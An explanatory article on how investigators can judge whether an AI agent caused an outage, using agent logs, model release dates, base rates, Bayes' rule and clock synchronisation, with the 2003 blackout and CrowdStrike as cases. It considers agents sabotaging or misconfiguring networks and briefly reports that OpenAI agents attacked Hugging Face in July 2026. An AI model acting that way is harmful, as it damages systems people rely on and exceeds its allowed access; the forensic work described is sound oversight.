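# Agent Logs and Release Dates as Evidence that an AI System Caused a Disaster

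## What a match in time can and cannot show

An AI agent is software in which a language model runs commands, edits files and changes settings on other computers, often without a person approving each step. Agents usually keep a log, a file that lists each action and when it happened. When a bank, a power grid or an air traffic network fails without warning, and an agent had access to it, investigators can search that log for an action just before the failure. They can also check whether a developer had recently released a new AI model. People offer both kinds of timing as evidence that an AI system caused a disaster, but one is stronger evidence than the other.

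A *release coincidence* is a disaster that occurs days or weeks after a developer releases an AI model, with no recorded action linking the two. *Log coupling* is a close match in time, usually within seconds, between an agent's logged action and the *onset* of a failure. Onset is the moment the failure began, which can be well before anyone notices it. In both cases, the investigator has to determine whether the AI system's action caused the failure. An action counts as a cause here if the failure would not have happened when it did had the agent not acted and everything else stayed the same.

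### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures in the United States shows how readily people draw conclusions from timing. Microsoft's email and Teams services went down on 12 November 2026. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures across the country. Customers of Chase bank had trouble reaching their money on 16 November, and Apple's payment and cloud services failed on 17 November. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that many people online immediately blamed AI agents. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, did too, though more cautiously. In television remarks quoted in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026), he described AI programs that rewrite code and so disrupt everything connected to it, but he didn't name one.

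In FOX 5 Atlanta's *FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial*, Rajiv Garg, a business professor at Emory University, said he had read nothing to indicate a link. He still argued from the timing that "there has to be a connection", either misinformation or careless use of AI, because software patches had disrupted so many large organisations within one week. He called the likelihood of the same problem striking all of them "very, very low".

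The chance of a match in time arising by coincidence depends on the *base rate*, which is how often an event of a given kind happens anyway. Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints about services that have stopped working, counts an outage as large when one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Downdetector records a little more than one of these a week. If the rate is 1.1 a week and outages strike independently of one another, about 2.6% of weeks will have four or more, or one or two weeks a year. The November week in question had four. Christmas week and a week in June had more, so real outages cluster somewhat more than this simple model predicts, which makes another cluster even less surprising. Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, called the November cluster "a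 bit of a coincidence".

Downdetector's figures do not identify causes, so they can show that the cluster needs no common cause but cannot rule one out. Microsoft blamed a software defect in its network servers, and the FAA blamed a flood of data traffic that destabilised old telecommunications equipment. Both said they had found no sign that AI was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). These findings are preliminary, and each comes from the organisation whose own system failed, so a sceptic might reasonably wait for more evidence. But they identify a fault and describe how it spread, which Garg's argument from timing does not do.

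### Three claims about one failure

None of the public argument about November turned on an agent's log. To see what a log would add, consider an invented case.

A payment network stops processing transactions at 14:07:32 UTC. An AI agent has operator access to the network and can change its settings as a human operator could. The agent's log shows a configuration command at 14:07:30, two seconds before the stop. The developer released the model behind the agent 17 days earlier.

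A newspaper that ran the headline "New AI model brings down payment network" would be making three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the model's release led to the harm, meaning that the network would have kept running if the developer had held the model back. This can be false even if the agent's command did stop the network, because the previous model might have issued the same command. It can also be true when no agent touched the network. Walker describes one way this could happen. AI models now find software flaws very quickly, organisations rush to patch those flaws before attackers use them, and hurried patches sometimes break things. Senator Mark Warner has offered much the same explanation for the November outages. If he is right, AI models contributed to those outages in a way that agents' logs would not record.

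Another, much narrower claim is that this particular agent's command caused this particular stop. A log can help settle this claim more than the others.

The headline also suggests that the agent intended to stop the network when it issued the command. Timing is relevant to the claims about release and action, but it does not establish intent. The gap would be two seconds whether the agent was sabotaging the network, had set a wrong value by mistake, or was following an operator's instruction exactly.

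### Why coming first is not enough

A cause must come before its effect. *The Environment and Disease*, a 1965 paper by the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill, lists this requirement among nine considerations for judging whether something associated with an illness causes it. Epidemiologists have since tended to treat it as the only one of the nine that a causal claim must meet.

Timing is mainly useful for ruling out causes. If the payment network really stopped at 14:07:29, the command at 14:07:30 did not stop it, however suspicious the command looks, though it might still have made recovery harder. Finding that a command came first is much weaker evidence. Suppose an investigator knew only that the command and the stop happened on the same day. An unrelated command would still have come first about half the time, so learning that the command came first should at most double the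 odds that it caused the stop. A release date that precedes a failure is no evidence at all, because every failure comes after some model's release.

The length of the gap between the command and the stop is more informative than their order, but only if the reader knows the action's *latency*, the time it needs to produce its effect. If the payment network applies a configuration change within one to three seconds, a stop two seconds after the command is what a harmful command would produce. If the network takes ten minutes to apply a change, the same two-second gap counts in the agent's favour, although people tend to assume that a shorter gap is always more damning.

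The delay between a cause and its effect can also be very long. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced its November outage to an update it had made in July. The update passed its load tests, partly because Microsoft ran them on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. It did damage only after an unrelated problem took nearly 14% of the servers' capacity out of service and an automated system moved Teams traffic onto the servers that also carried email. *Microsoft Outage Explained* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) puts the traffic move at 01:07 UTC on 12 November and the start of the outage at 16:20, more than 15 hours later. Anyone who searched the logs only for the seconds before 16:20 would have found whatever happened to be logged then and missed the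 update, the lost capacity and the traffic move.

Investigators might not even have searched around 16:20, when the outage began. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft's engineers worked out only by 19:20, three hours after onset, that their problem was the number of unavailable servers and not a spike in traffic. An investigator who measures from the diagnosis, or from the first complaint, will compare the agent's actions with the wrong time, and even a match to within two seconds will be worthless as evidence.

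Microsoft's account also shows that a failure can have several causes, since the defect did no harm until load rose and capacity fell. Like that traffic move, an agent's command could be a routine step that causes a system already close to failing to fail. The command would still be a cause by the plain test, because without it the system would not have failed when it did. But a finding that named the agent and left out the defect would mislead whoever had to prevent the next failure.

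### Weighing the match

The investigator has to choose a *coincidence window*, the longest gap between an action and the disaster's onset that will count as a match. The window should be based on how long the action would take to have its effect, and it should be set before anyone reads the log. Someone who has already read the log can make the window just wide enough to include the nearest suspicious entry.

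A longer time window includes more actions unrelated to the failure. On average, their number is the base rate of such actions multiplied by the length of the window. How often the agent acts matters just as much as the window's length. If it issues a configuration command every second, the log will contain one just before any failure.

The *likelihood ratio* combines these considerations by dividing the probability of the evidence if the agent caused the failure by its probability if the agent did not. Garg addressed only the second probability when he said that so many disruptions in one week would be very unlikely without a connection. He did not say how likely careless use of AI would be to break Microsoft, the FAA, Chase and Apple within the same six days. That might also be very unlikely, in which case the timing does little to distinguish the two explanations.

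An investigator also needs *prior odds*, the odds that the agent was the cause, estimated without the timing evidence. Failed hardware, bad updates, overload and staff mistakes caused outages in payment networks long before agents had access to them. The network's own history of outages and what the agent's access allowed it to change are sensible places to start.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, joins the two quantities. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

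**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Write C for "the agent's command caused the stop" and E for the match in time, and the same rule reads:

P(C given E) / P(not C given E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E given C) / P(E given not C)]

This example uses the payment network, with figures chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose the prior odds that the agent's command stopped the network are 1 to 50. If the command did stop it, the probability of finding a logged command inside the window is 0.8, not 1, because the effect might have taken longer than the window allows. If the agent had nothing to do with the stop, the probability of finding such a command there anyway is 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.02 = 40, so the posterior odds are 40 to 50, which is a probability of 40 / (40 + 50), or about 44%.

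So even when chance would produce such a match only one time in fifty, it is still slightly more likely that the agent did not cause the disaster than that it did. People hear "a 2% chance of a coincidence" and conclude that there is a 98% chance the agent did it, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the probability of a match if the agent did not cause the disaster with the probability that the agent did not cause it, given a match, and it ignores the prior odds.

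The same log entry can give very different probabilities, depending on the prior odds and how often the agent issues commands. If the prior odds are 1 to 4, perhaps because the same agent has stopped the network before, the match brings the probability to about 91%. If the prior odds are 1 to 50, as before, but the agent has a 40% chance of issuing a command in the window on any ordinary afternoon, the likelihood ratio drops to 2 and the probability to about 4%.

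Forensic scientists have long divided the work this way, with the expert reporting a likelihood ratio and the court supplying its own prior odds. Some statisticians object that a judge or juror cannot simply multiply their own odds by an expert's ratio, because the ratio depends on the expert's assumptions. This objection is especially strong for agent logs. An expert who reports a ratio of 40 assumes that the agent's clock and the network's clock agreed to within a fraction of a second, that nobody had added or deleted entries, and that the agent's commands fall at random with respect to failures.

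The assumption of randomness is the easiest to overlook. Suppose part of the agent's job is to watch the payment network and adjust settings when transactions slow down. If transactions began to slow at 14:07:28, the agent may have issued its command because the network was already failing. Such an agent's commands will cluster around failures it did not cause, and its average number of commands per day will not reveal this. A record of the steps between the command and the failure would reveal it, by showing whether the network accepted the new setting, what the setting changed, and which part stopped first.

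The thesis to test is that a narrow window between an agent's action and a failure is strong evidence that the agent caused it only if matching actions are rare, the records are sound, and investigators can trace the steps from the action to the harm. The third condition is the most open to dispute, since a rare enough match in sound records would greatly raise the odds that the agent was the cause, even without traced steps. But an agent that reacts to trouble can also produce such a match, and investigators cannot tell from two timestamps alone whether the agent caused the trouble or responded to it.

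## How much a recent model release counts

The developer released the model behind the payment network's agent 17 days before the network stopped. This timing is weak evidence that the agent caused the failure, because for most of 2026 a failure unrelated to AI would nearly always have come within a few weeks of a model release too.

### The chance that some release came first

Suppose developers release models at random moments, at a steady average rate of λ (the Greek letter lambda) releases per day. A window of W days then contains λW releases on average. Statisticians call this a Poisson process, and in such a process the probability that the window contains no release at all is e^(−λW), where e is about 2.718. So a failure at a random moment has the following probability of coming within W days of at least one release:

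**P(release in the window) = 1 − e^(−λW)**

With an illustrative 30 releases a year and a window of 21 days, λW is 30/365 × 21, or about 1.73. Since e^(−1.73) is about 0.18, the probability of at least one release in the window is about 82%.

That figure is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The numerator cannot be more than 1, so the ratio is at most 1/0.82, or about 1.2. If the odds that a new model caused the payment network to stop were 1 to 50 before anyone considered the release date, the recent release raises the odds to at most 1.2 to 50, and the probability from 2.0% to at most 2.4%.

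If there were only one release a year, and someone named the model before any failure happened, the three weeks after its release would cover 21 of 365 days, or about 6%. The ratio could then be as high as 17, and the same prior odds would give a probability of about 26%. But the ratio reaches 17 only if every harm the model caused would appear within three weeks. If half of them would take longer, the ratio falls to about 9. Long delays do happen, as Microsoft's dormant July update showed.

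The rarity of the disaster affects the prior odds, not how much a recent release counts as evidence. A once-in-a-decade blackout and a ten-minute email outage are equally likely to follow a release if neither has anything to do with AI. Rarity matters to the prior odds because when ordinary causes almost never produce a certain kind of failure, every unusual explanation becomes more plausible, not only a new AI model.

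### Counting the releases of 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, publishes release dates for the models on its capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests. Its table, with data from 1 September 2026, lists 58 models released since the start of the year, on 45 different dates. The true number is probably higher, because the table leaves out models with no score on the index.

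Someone who thinks 45 is too many might count only the best-known developers, or only the most capable models. The table below shows how each choice changes the result for a 21-day window over the 243 days from 1 January to 31 August.

| Releases counted | Release dates | Chance by the formula | Share of days covered | Highest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models in Epoch's table | 45 | 98% | 94% | 1.1 |
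| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI | 23 | 86% | 88% | 1.1 |
| Anthropic alone | 7 | 45% | 55% | 1.8 |
| Models that set a record on the index | 4 | 29% | 37% | 2.7 |

The last column uses the share of days covered, counted from the calendar. A day counts as covered if a release fell on that day or on any of the 21 days before it, including releases from late 2025. The formula assumes random timing, which would make some windows overlap. It gives a lower figure for the record-setting models because their four releases were too far apart for any windows to overlap.

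The five best-known developers released models on 23 dates, a rate of about 35 a year, which is close to the illustrative figure of 30. Their uncovered days all fell between 8 January and 4 February. On every day from 5 February to the end of August, at least one of the five had released a model in the previous three weeks. The longest gap between their release dates was exactly 21 days, from 9 to 30 June.

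Similarly, all but at most six days of September fell within the three weeks after a major release. In Epoch's table, xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August) and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash (13 August) cover the days up to 3 September. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September, which extends the covered period to the 22nd. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) dates the start of that rollout to 3 September, which extends it to the 24th. One more release between the 9th and the 25th would have covered the remaining days, 25 to 30 September.

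### Choosing the match afterwards

These figures hold only if someone fixed the window and the list of models before looking at the dates. People rarely do this, and each choice they make after seeing the dates exaggerates how surprising the match is.

The window for counting a release as recent has to be the longest gap between release and failure that would have prompted the same accusation. Suppose a failure comes two days after a release and a commentator remarks that it happened "within two days". At the five developers' release rate, a two-day window would contain a release only about 17% of the time, which suggests a likelihood ratio of nearly 6. But if the commentator would have found a gap of three weeks just as suspicious, the relevant chance is 86%.

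The choice of model also affects how much a recent release counts. If 20 families of models each have one release a year at a random date, any one of them has about a 6% chance of a release in the three weeks before a failure. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.94^20, or about 71%. Someone who finds the family that matches and then calculates the odds for that family alone will report 6% instead of 71%.

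A person can also start from a release and look for something that went wrong afterwards. According to Downdetector's figures, the US has about 1.1 large outages a week. At that rate, there is a 96% chance of at least one in the three weeks after any release. Someone who would also accept a blackout, a bank failure or a halt to air traffic will almost always find something.

An investigator usually arrives too late to predict the disaster, but can ask a colleague who hasn't seen the release dates to decide which models count and how long a gap is too long. If that isn't possible, the investigator can use the widest window and the longest list of models that anyone would plausibly have cited. This gives the lowest ratio, which for 2026 is close to 1.

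### What a release date leaves out

Even a match chosen in advance depends on the release date being when the model could first do harm, and the release date is often later than that. Epoch AI's more detailed table gives OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. The model existed during the 117 days between them, but most of the public could not use it. The same table includes pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, which testers could evaluate before the model came out on 23 April 2026. A model running inside its developer's offices can cause damage before it has a release date.

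A model's release date is sometimes unclear. Epoch's two tables give 19 February, 9 April and 24 June 2025 for xAI's Grok-3 mini, depending on the table and column. Three-week windows starting on those dates don't overlap, so a failure in late April would fall only in the window that starts on 9 April.

Access then spreads unevenly. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that the model would go to "a limited set of organizations" on the first day and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5.1, the counterpart of Fable 5.1, to vetted partners. Access can also be interrupted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an earlier announcement that the company had restored access to Claude Fable 5. Slow or interrupted access lowers the numerator of the likelihood ratio, because a larger share of the harm a model will ever do comes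 after its first three weeks.

For the payment network, the date the operator switched the agent to the new model is more useful than the 17 days since release. If the operator switched it that morning, the agent had been running on the new model for a few hours. If the operator hadn't switched it yet, the newspaper's headline is wrong. A launch date cannot establish which model an agent was running. This also applies to the public launch of GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, in the week when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

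### The worm and the blackout of 2003

People made the same kind of argument after the blackout of August 2003, the largest in North American history up to that time. Security specialists first noticed Blaster, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), on 11 August. Three days later, the power failed for an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. The timing led to speculation that the worm or its internet traffic had triggered the blackout or made it worse (The Register, 2004).

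This was better evidence than a model release would be today, because disruptive worms were much rarer than model releases are now. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) mentions one other from that year, Slammer, in January. With two such worms a year, two-week windows chosen in advance would cover about 8% of days, allowing a likelihood ratio of up to 13. The prior odds were also not negligible, because Slammer had taken down monitoring computers at an idled nuclear plant owned by FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility at the centre of the blackout.

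The security specialist Bruce Schneier made the strongest public case that the Blaster worm contributed to the August 2003 blackout. "The coincidence is too obvious to ignore," he wrote, as quoted in TaoSecurity's *Bruce Schneier on Northeast Blackout* (2003). Besides the date, he relied on the official interim report's timeline of computer failures at FirstEnergy, which he discussed in *Internet Worms and Critical Infrastructure*. The alarm software failed at 2:14 p.m., several remote consoles at 2:20, the main alarm server at 2:41 and its backup at 2:54. This looked to him like a worm spreading through the company's machines. In *Blaster and the Great Blackout*, he accepted that the computers controlling power generation and delivery were cut off from the internet and unaffected. He suspected that Blaster had disabled the alarms, so that a small problem grew while nobody noticed. *Did Blaster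 worm play a role in August 14 blackout?* adds that Representative Edward Markey reportedly told a congressional hearing that the worm had hit FirstEnergy a few days before the power failed.

The Task Force's Security Working Group looked for any malicious cyber event that had caused the blackout or significantly contributed to it. The group interviewed staff at FirstEnergy, neighbouring utilities and the organisations that coordinate the grid. It also reviewed telephone transcripts, intelligence reports and a modelling study, done for the Department of Homeland Security, of whether Blaster's spread correlated with the outage. It found no evidence that any worm or virus had affected the power systems of the companies directly involved. The group concluded that a software failure "not linked to malicious activity" may have contributed significantly. FirstEnergy's alarm program had stopped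 working, and its operators received no warning when a major transmission line failed at 3:05 p.m. In its full report, the Task Force put most of the blame on FirstEnergy for poor communication, inadequate training and letting trees grow too close to its lines.

The group reported that it had found no sign of Blaster, but it had not searched the records most likely to contain one. It had decided that it did not need to analyse log data from routers, firewalls, intrusion detection systems or the utilities' control software. Its timeline of the computer failures came from conversations with staff, so its times were approximate, and the Task Force later recommended recorders with synchronised clocks. These gaps left room for disagreement, and Schneier still held in *Did the Chinese PLA Attack the U.S. Power Grid?* that Blaster had caused the computer failures.

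The Task Force has the better case because it can explain the blackout step by step without a worm. But its explanation left much more doubt than it needed to. A date match with a ratio of 13 is a good reason to check the logs, and the alarm servers' logs were the obvious place to find out whether Blaster had reached those servers.

### When release timing is informative

The timing of a release becomes strong evidence when some systems received the new software and others didn't. The CrowdStrike outage is a very clear example. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. More than 8 million Windows systems began crashing and restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27.

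According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the computers at risk were Windows machines with version 7.11 or later of the Falcon sensor (the part installed on each machine) that were online during those 78 minutes and received the file. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, as were Windows computers that first connected after 05:27. A power failure or a general internet fault would have hit machines in both groups. CrowdStrike was investigating itself, but it blamed its own product, and customers could check part of the finding. Its *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave the faulty file's timestamp, 04:09, so that they could identify it.

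The product's release date would not have helped. CrowdStrike had made version 7.11, which already contained the underlying fault, generally available on 28 February, 142 days before the outage. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part of the software expected 21 inputs while another supplied only 20. Configuration files sent out in March and April accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it. One of the July additions required a particular value there, so the software tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. A three-week window after the February release would have missed the outage, but the times when individual machines received the July file closely matched the harm.

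The same reasoning works for an AI model. Suppose the payment network had 20 data centres and its operator had given the new model control of five. Four centres fail, all of them among those five. There are 4,845 ways to choose four centres out of 20, and only five of those ways include only centres the model controlled. If the failures had nothing to do with the model and struck centres at random, the chance of this pattern would be about 0.1%. If the model would damage only centres it controlled, the likelihood ratio is about 970, compared with 1.2 for the release date.

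The ratio of 970 depends on the "at random" assumption. Operators often try new software first at their newest or least important sites, which may share a power supply or a supplier that other sites don't use. An investigator has to check whether the five centres had anything else in common before relying on the ratio.

A staggered rollout helps with this problem, because a shared weakness would not usually make each group fail just after its own switch to the new software. Suppose an operator moves five groups of sites to a new model on five different dates, and each group begins to fail about two days after its own move. Five groups can fail in 120 different orders, so failures in random order would match the rollout order less than 1% of the time, even before counting the similar delays. Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new sensor versions in stages, starting with its own staff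 and then early adopters, but it sent configuration files such as the July one to everybody at once. It now releases those in stages too, mainly to limit damage, but this will also let investigators compare groups after a future failure.

Withdrawing the new model can also help show whether it caused the failures. If they stop when the operator goes back to the old model and return when the new one is restored, an outside cause would have had to stop and start at the same times. A single withdrawal is weaker evidence, because operators tend to withdraw software when failures are at their worst, and the failures would often have decreased anyway. Operators also usually try several other repairs at the same time.

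A slow recovery after an update is withdrawn doesn't rule out the update as the cause. When CrowdStrike withdrew its file at 05:27, computers that connected afterwards were safe, but many that had already crashed could not stay online long enough to receive the correction and had to be repaired by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July, and about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation, by 29 July. An investigator who looked only at the machines that were already down would have seen little change at 05:27, so the number of new failures after the withdrawal is a better measure.

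## Checking the clocks

The two-second gap between the agent's command and the payment network's stop was calculated from the logs of two different machines. It is accurate only if their clocks agreed. If the agent's clock was three seconds slow, the agent issued its command at 14:07:33, a second after the network had stopped, so the command did not cause the stop.

### Why a logged time can be wrong

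A machine's *clock offset* is the difference between the time its clock shows and the reference time, usually UTC. The offset changes because every clock runs slightly fast or slow, which engineers call drift. A computer's quartz clock might gain 20 millionths of a second every second, or about 1.7 seconds a day. An investigator who compares two uncorrected clocks a week after the failure could therefore find a 12-second difference that did not exist when the network stopped. Someone may also have reset one of the clocks during the repairs.

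Many agents run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical machine, the host. If the host pauses a virtual machine, its clock can stop too and then lag until something corrects it. Software may also abruptly set back a clock that is running ahead, so that later log entries carry earlier times than the entries above them.

Time zones cause larger errors, though usually more obvious ones. One log may use UTC and another local time, and entries don't always include the zone. When US clocks went back on 1 November 2026, every local time between 1:00 and 2:00 a.m. occurred twice. Rounding causes smaller errors. If both logs drop fractions of a second, an entry marked 14:07:30 can be from any moment between 14:07:30 and 14:07:31, and a recorded gap of two seconds can really be anywhere between one and three.

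Even with a perfect clock, an investigator has to find out what the timestamp marks. A log may record when the model requested a command, when the software around the model sent it, when the network started to apply it, when the network reported that it had finished, or when a program wrote the log entry to disk. If the payment agent's log records completion, a command that stopped the network may have a timestamp later than the stop. The log may even contain only an error, recorded when the agent gave up waiting for a reply. An investigator who mistook either timestamp for the start of the command would wrongly clear the agent. A time that the model wrote in its own notes is even weaker evidence. A language model has no clock, so the time may be made up unless a program supplied it.

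Programs also buffer log entries, holding them in memory and writing them in batches. Buffering doesn't affect the timestamps if the program stamps each entry when the event happens. But if a second machine stamps the entries as they arrive, a whole batch can show the time it arrived instead of the times of the events.

James and Jang (2017), in *Update Thresholds of More Accurate Time Stamp for Event Reconstruction*, measured this kind of delay on 25 computers running Windows XP or Windows 7. They opened a web browser and timed how long Windows took to update the files that investigators use as traces of that action. For Internet Explorer, the updates took 27.4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 16.76 seconds, and the slowest took about 76 seconds. They recommend treating a timestamp as evidence of a range of times, allowing up to 61 seconds for the delay (the average plus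 two standard deviations). If one action left files stamped 14:08:00 and 14:08:20, it happened between 14:07:19, which is 61 seconds before the later stamp, and 14:08:00, the earlier stamp.

Those were old machines, and a program that writes directly to a log should be much faster, so the 27-second figure is not suitable for an agent. An investigator can still use the method by running the same agent software on a similar machine and measuring how far its timestamps lag behind its actions.

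### Putting two logs on one timeline

The investigator begins by listing every clock used to timestamp the logs, often more than two. Times for the payment agent's actions might come from its virtual machine, the model provider's servers and the network's control server. Each data centre might have recorded the stop using its own clock. For each clock, the investigator looks for synchronisation records, which show when the machine last compared its clock with a reference and how large the difference was.

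Most computers make this comparison using the Network Time Protocol (NTP). A machine sends a request to a time server and notes the time on its own clock, T1. The server notes when the request arrives, T2, and when it sends its reply, T3. The machine notes when the reply arrives, T4. It then calculates how far the server's clock is ahead of its own, and how long the messages spent travelling:

**difference = [(T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)] / 2**

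**travel time = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2)**

Suppose the machine sends its request at 100.00 seconds, the server receives it at 103.05 and replies at 103.06, and the reply arrives at 100.11. The server's clock is then (3.05 + 2.95) / 2 = 3.00 seconds ahead of the machine's. The messages spent 0.10 seconds travelling, and the formula assumes that each direction took half of that. If one direction took nearly all of it, the result is wrong by at most 0.05 seconds. NTP can therefore keep clocks within a small fraction of a second of each other, but only while the machine can reach a time server. If an operator has disconnected an agent from the internet for safety, its machine may no longer be able to reach one.

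If the synchronisation records are missing, the investigator can align the logs using events that both systems recorded. Suppose both machines recorded the payment agent logging in to the network's control server at noon and again at 16:00. The server's clock was 1.0 seconds ahead of the agent's at noon and 1.8 seconds ahead at 16:00, so it was gaining 0.2 seconds an hour and would have been about 1.4 seconds ahead at 14:07. If the time of the stop came from the server's clock, the network stopped at about 14:07:30.6 by the agent's clock, which is 0.6 seconds after the agent's change instead of two. If the network takes one to three seconds to apply a change, 0.6 seconds is too short for the agent's change to have caused the stop, so the close match is evidence in the agent's favour.

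This estimate has its own errors. Each login message took time to travel, which makes the server's clock look further ahead than it was. Messages from the server to the agent have the opposite effect, so the investigator should use both kinds, as NTP does. Two logins are also too few to show whether the drift was steady. A third at 14:00 would help show whether someone had reset a clock in between.

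The investigator then gives each time an error range that covers clock error, rounding and any delay in stamping the entry, and checks whether the command still comes first for all possible times within those ranges. Reconstructed times generally need wider ranges. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, used such times in studying the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### The unsynchronised recorders of 2003

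The investigators of the August 2003 blackout had to align thousands of events, many of them very close together. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid and ran the technical investigation, found that more than 500 generating units and more than 400 transmission lines had shut down within eight minutes, most of them in the last 12 seconds. NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) explains that little of the data was precisely synchronised to a national time standard.

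The U.S./Canada Power Outage Task Force's *August 14, 2003 Outage Sequence of Events* (2003) explains that some timestamps were wrong because some computers had fallen behind and recorded events late, and because some clocks had not been calibrated to the national standard. The investigators identified events with reliable times and used them to check the others against several sources. NERC assigned teams to build sequences for different areas, set up a database to reconcile conflicting timestamps, and converted every time to Eastern Daylight Time.

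Reconstructing the sequence of events in the blackout took about three months, according to a 2023 retrospective by two power engineers, Robertson and Boston. Boston had been on the steering group for NERC's investigation. They report that clocks in different control areas, the parts of the grid that separate operators keep in balance, were several minutes apart. After a blackout in the US Southwest in 2011, investigators with better-synchronised data reconstructed the sequence within eight hours. That blackout was much smaller, so better clocks probably don't account for the whole improvement.

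Some of the times first published for the blackout were off by more than the payment network's two-second gap. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published its first timeline 29 days after the blackout, when it still did not know the exact second of some events. It put the failure of the Sammis-Star line in Ohio, after which the blackout began to spread beyond the north-east of the state, at 16:06:03. The Task Force's final report put that failure six seconds earlier, at 16:05:57, but moved the start of the next group of high-voltage line failures in Ohio one second later, from 16:08:58 to 16:08:59. An error in one shared clock would have moved both times in the same direction, so no single correction could have fixed the whole timeline.

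The Task Force recommended that regulators require GPS-synchronised recorders at every kind of facility whose data a future investigation might need. It wanted each device to timestamp events at the point of observation, so that a backlogged computer further along would not delay the timestamps.

NERC, whose standards are now legally binding on US grid companies, later set a precise rule in its standard PRC-002-2. It cites the 2003 recommendation as part of the background to the standard. *Electric Power Applications of Wide Area Time Synchronized Measurements* (Dagle, 2021) describes requirement 10.2, under which the clocks of devices that record faults and sequences of events must be within two milliseconds of UTC. Two clocks that comply can therefore differ by at most four milliseconds, one five-hundredth of the gap in the payment example.

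But this rule covers the devices that record a failure, not the machine an agent runs on or ordinary control-room data. *Time Synchronization in Electrical Power Transmission and Distribution Systems* (Goldstein, 2018) gives a much looser requirement for control-room data, of one to three seconds. If an agent ran part of a power grid through control-room software, investigators might know to within two milliseconds when a line failed, but only to within a few seconds when the agent acted. Almost all the uncertainty about the time between the two events would then come from the timing of the agent's action. Accurate clocks also cannot make up for missing recordings, which were a problem after the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

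### Finding the order without clocks

Sometimes an investigator can prove which event came first without trusting any clock. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport explained how in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, published in 1978. He defined a relation called "happened before" by three rules:

1. If two events occur in the same process (one running program), the earlier event happened before the later one.
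2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
3. If A happened before B, and B happened before C, then A happened before C.

If these rules put neither event first, Lamport calls the events concurrent, meaning that the messages between the programs don't determine their order. Concurrent events may have happened at different times.

Suppose the payment network's control server numbers its log entries in the order events happen. Entry 4,812 records that the server received the agent's command, and entry 4,815 records that the server stopped processing transactions. The agent must have sent the command before the server received it, so the command came before the stop, even if the timestamps in the agent's log and the server's log give the opposite order.

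The same reasoning can show that the trouble began before the agent's command. If the agent received an alert about slow transactions before it issued the command, the command did not start the slowdown, though it might still have turned it into a complete stop.

The relation shows only that one event could have influenced another. The numbering also needs checking, because a server that does many things at once may log events out of order. Influence can also travel by routes that the logs don't record. In Lamport's example, a person gives one computer an instruction and then telephones a friend, who gives an instruction to a second computer. If an operator phones a colleague about the payment network, phone records or interviews may be the only way to find the link.

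### How likely it is that the failure came first

Often the logs contain no message that settles the order of events, so the investigator must rely on the clocks. Suppose nobody could align the payment network's logs by shared events. Tests of similar machines suggest that errors in the agent's clock follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. Errors in the network's clock have a standard deviation of 1 second. Both sets of errors have a mean of zero and are independent of each other.

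The gap contains both errors. To combine independent errors, the investigator adds their squares and takes the square root:

**combined standard deviation = √(2² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.24 seconds**

If the investigator has no prior view of the order, and so treats every true gap as equally plausible beforehand, the true gap follows a normal distribution centred on the recorded 2 seconds. The failure came first if the true gap is below zero, which is 2 / 2.24, or 0.89, standard deviations below the centre. Writing Φ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value:

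**P(failure came first) = Φ(−0.89) ≈ 0.19**

So there is about a 19% chance that the network stopped before the agent issued the command, and about an 81% chance that the command came first. The 81% is not the probability that the command caused the stop. The length of the gap is even less certain than the order of the two events. If a harmful command would stop the network within one to three seconds, there is only about a 35% chance that the true gap is in that range.

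Most of the uncertainty comes from the agent's clock. A perfect clock on the network would reduce the chance that the failure came first only from 19% to 16%, while a perfect clock on the agent's machine would reduce it to about 2%. An investigator with limited time should therefore work on the worse clock first, even if the better one is easier to check.

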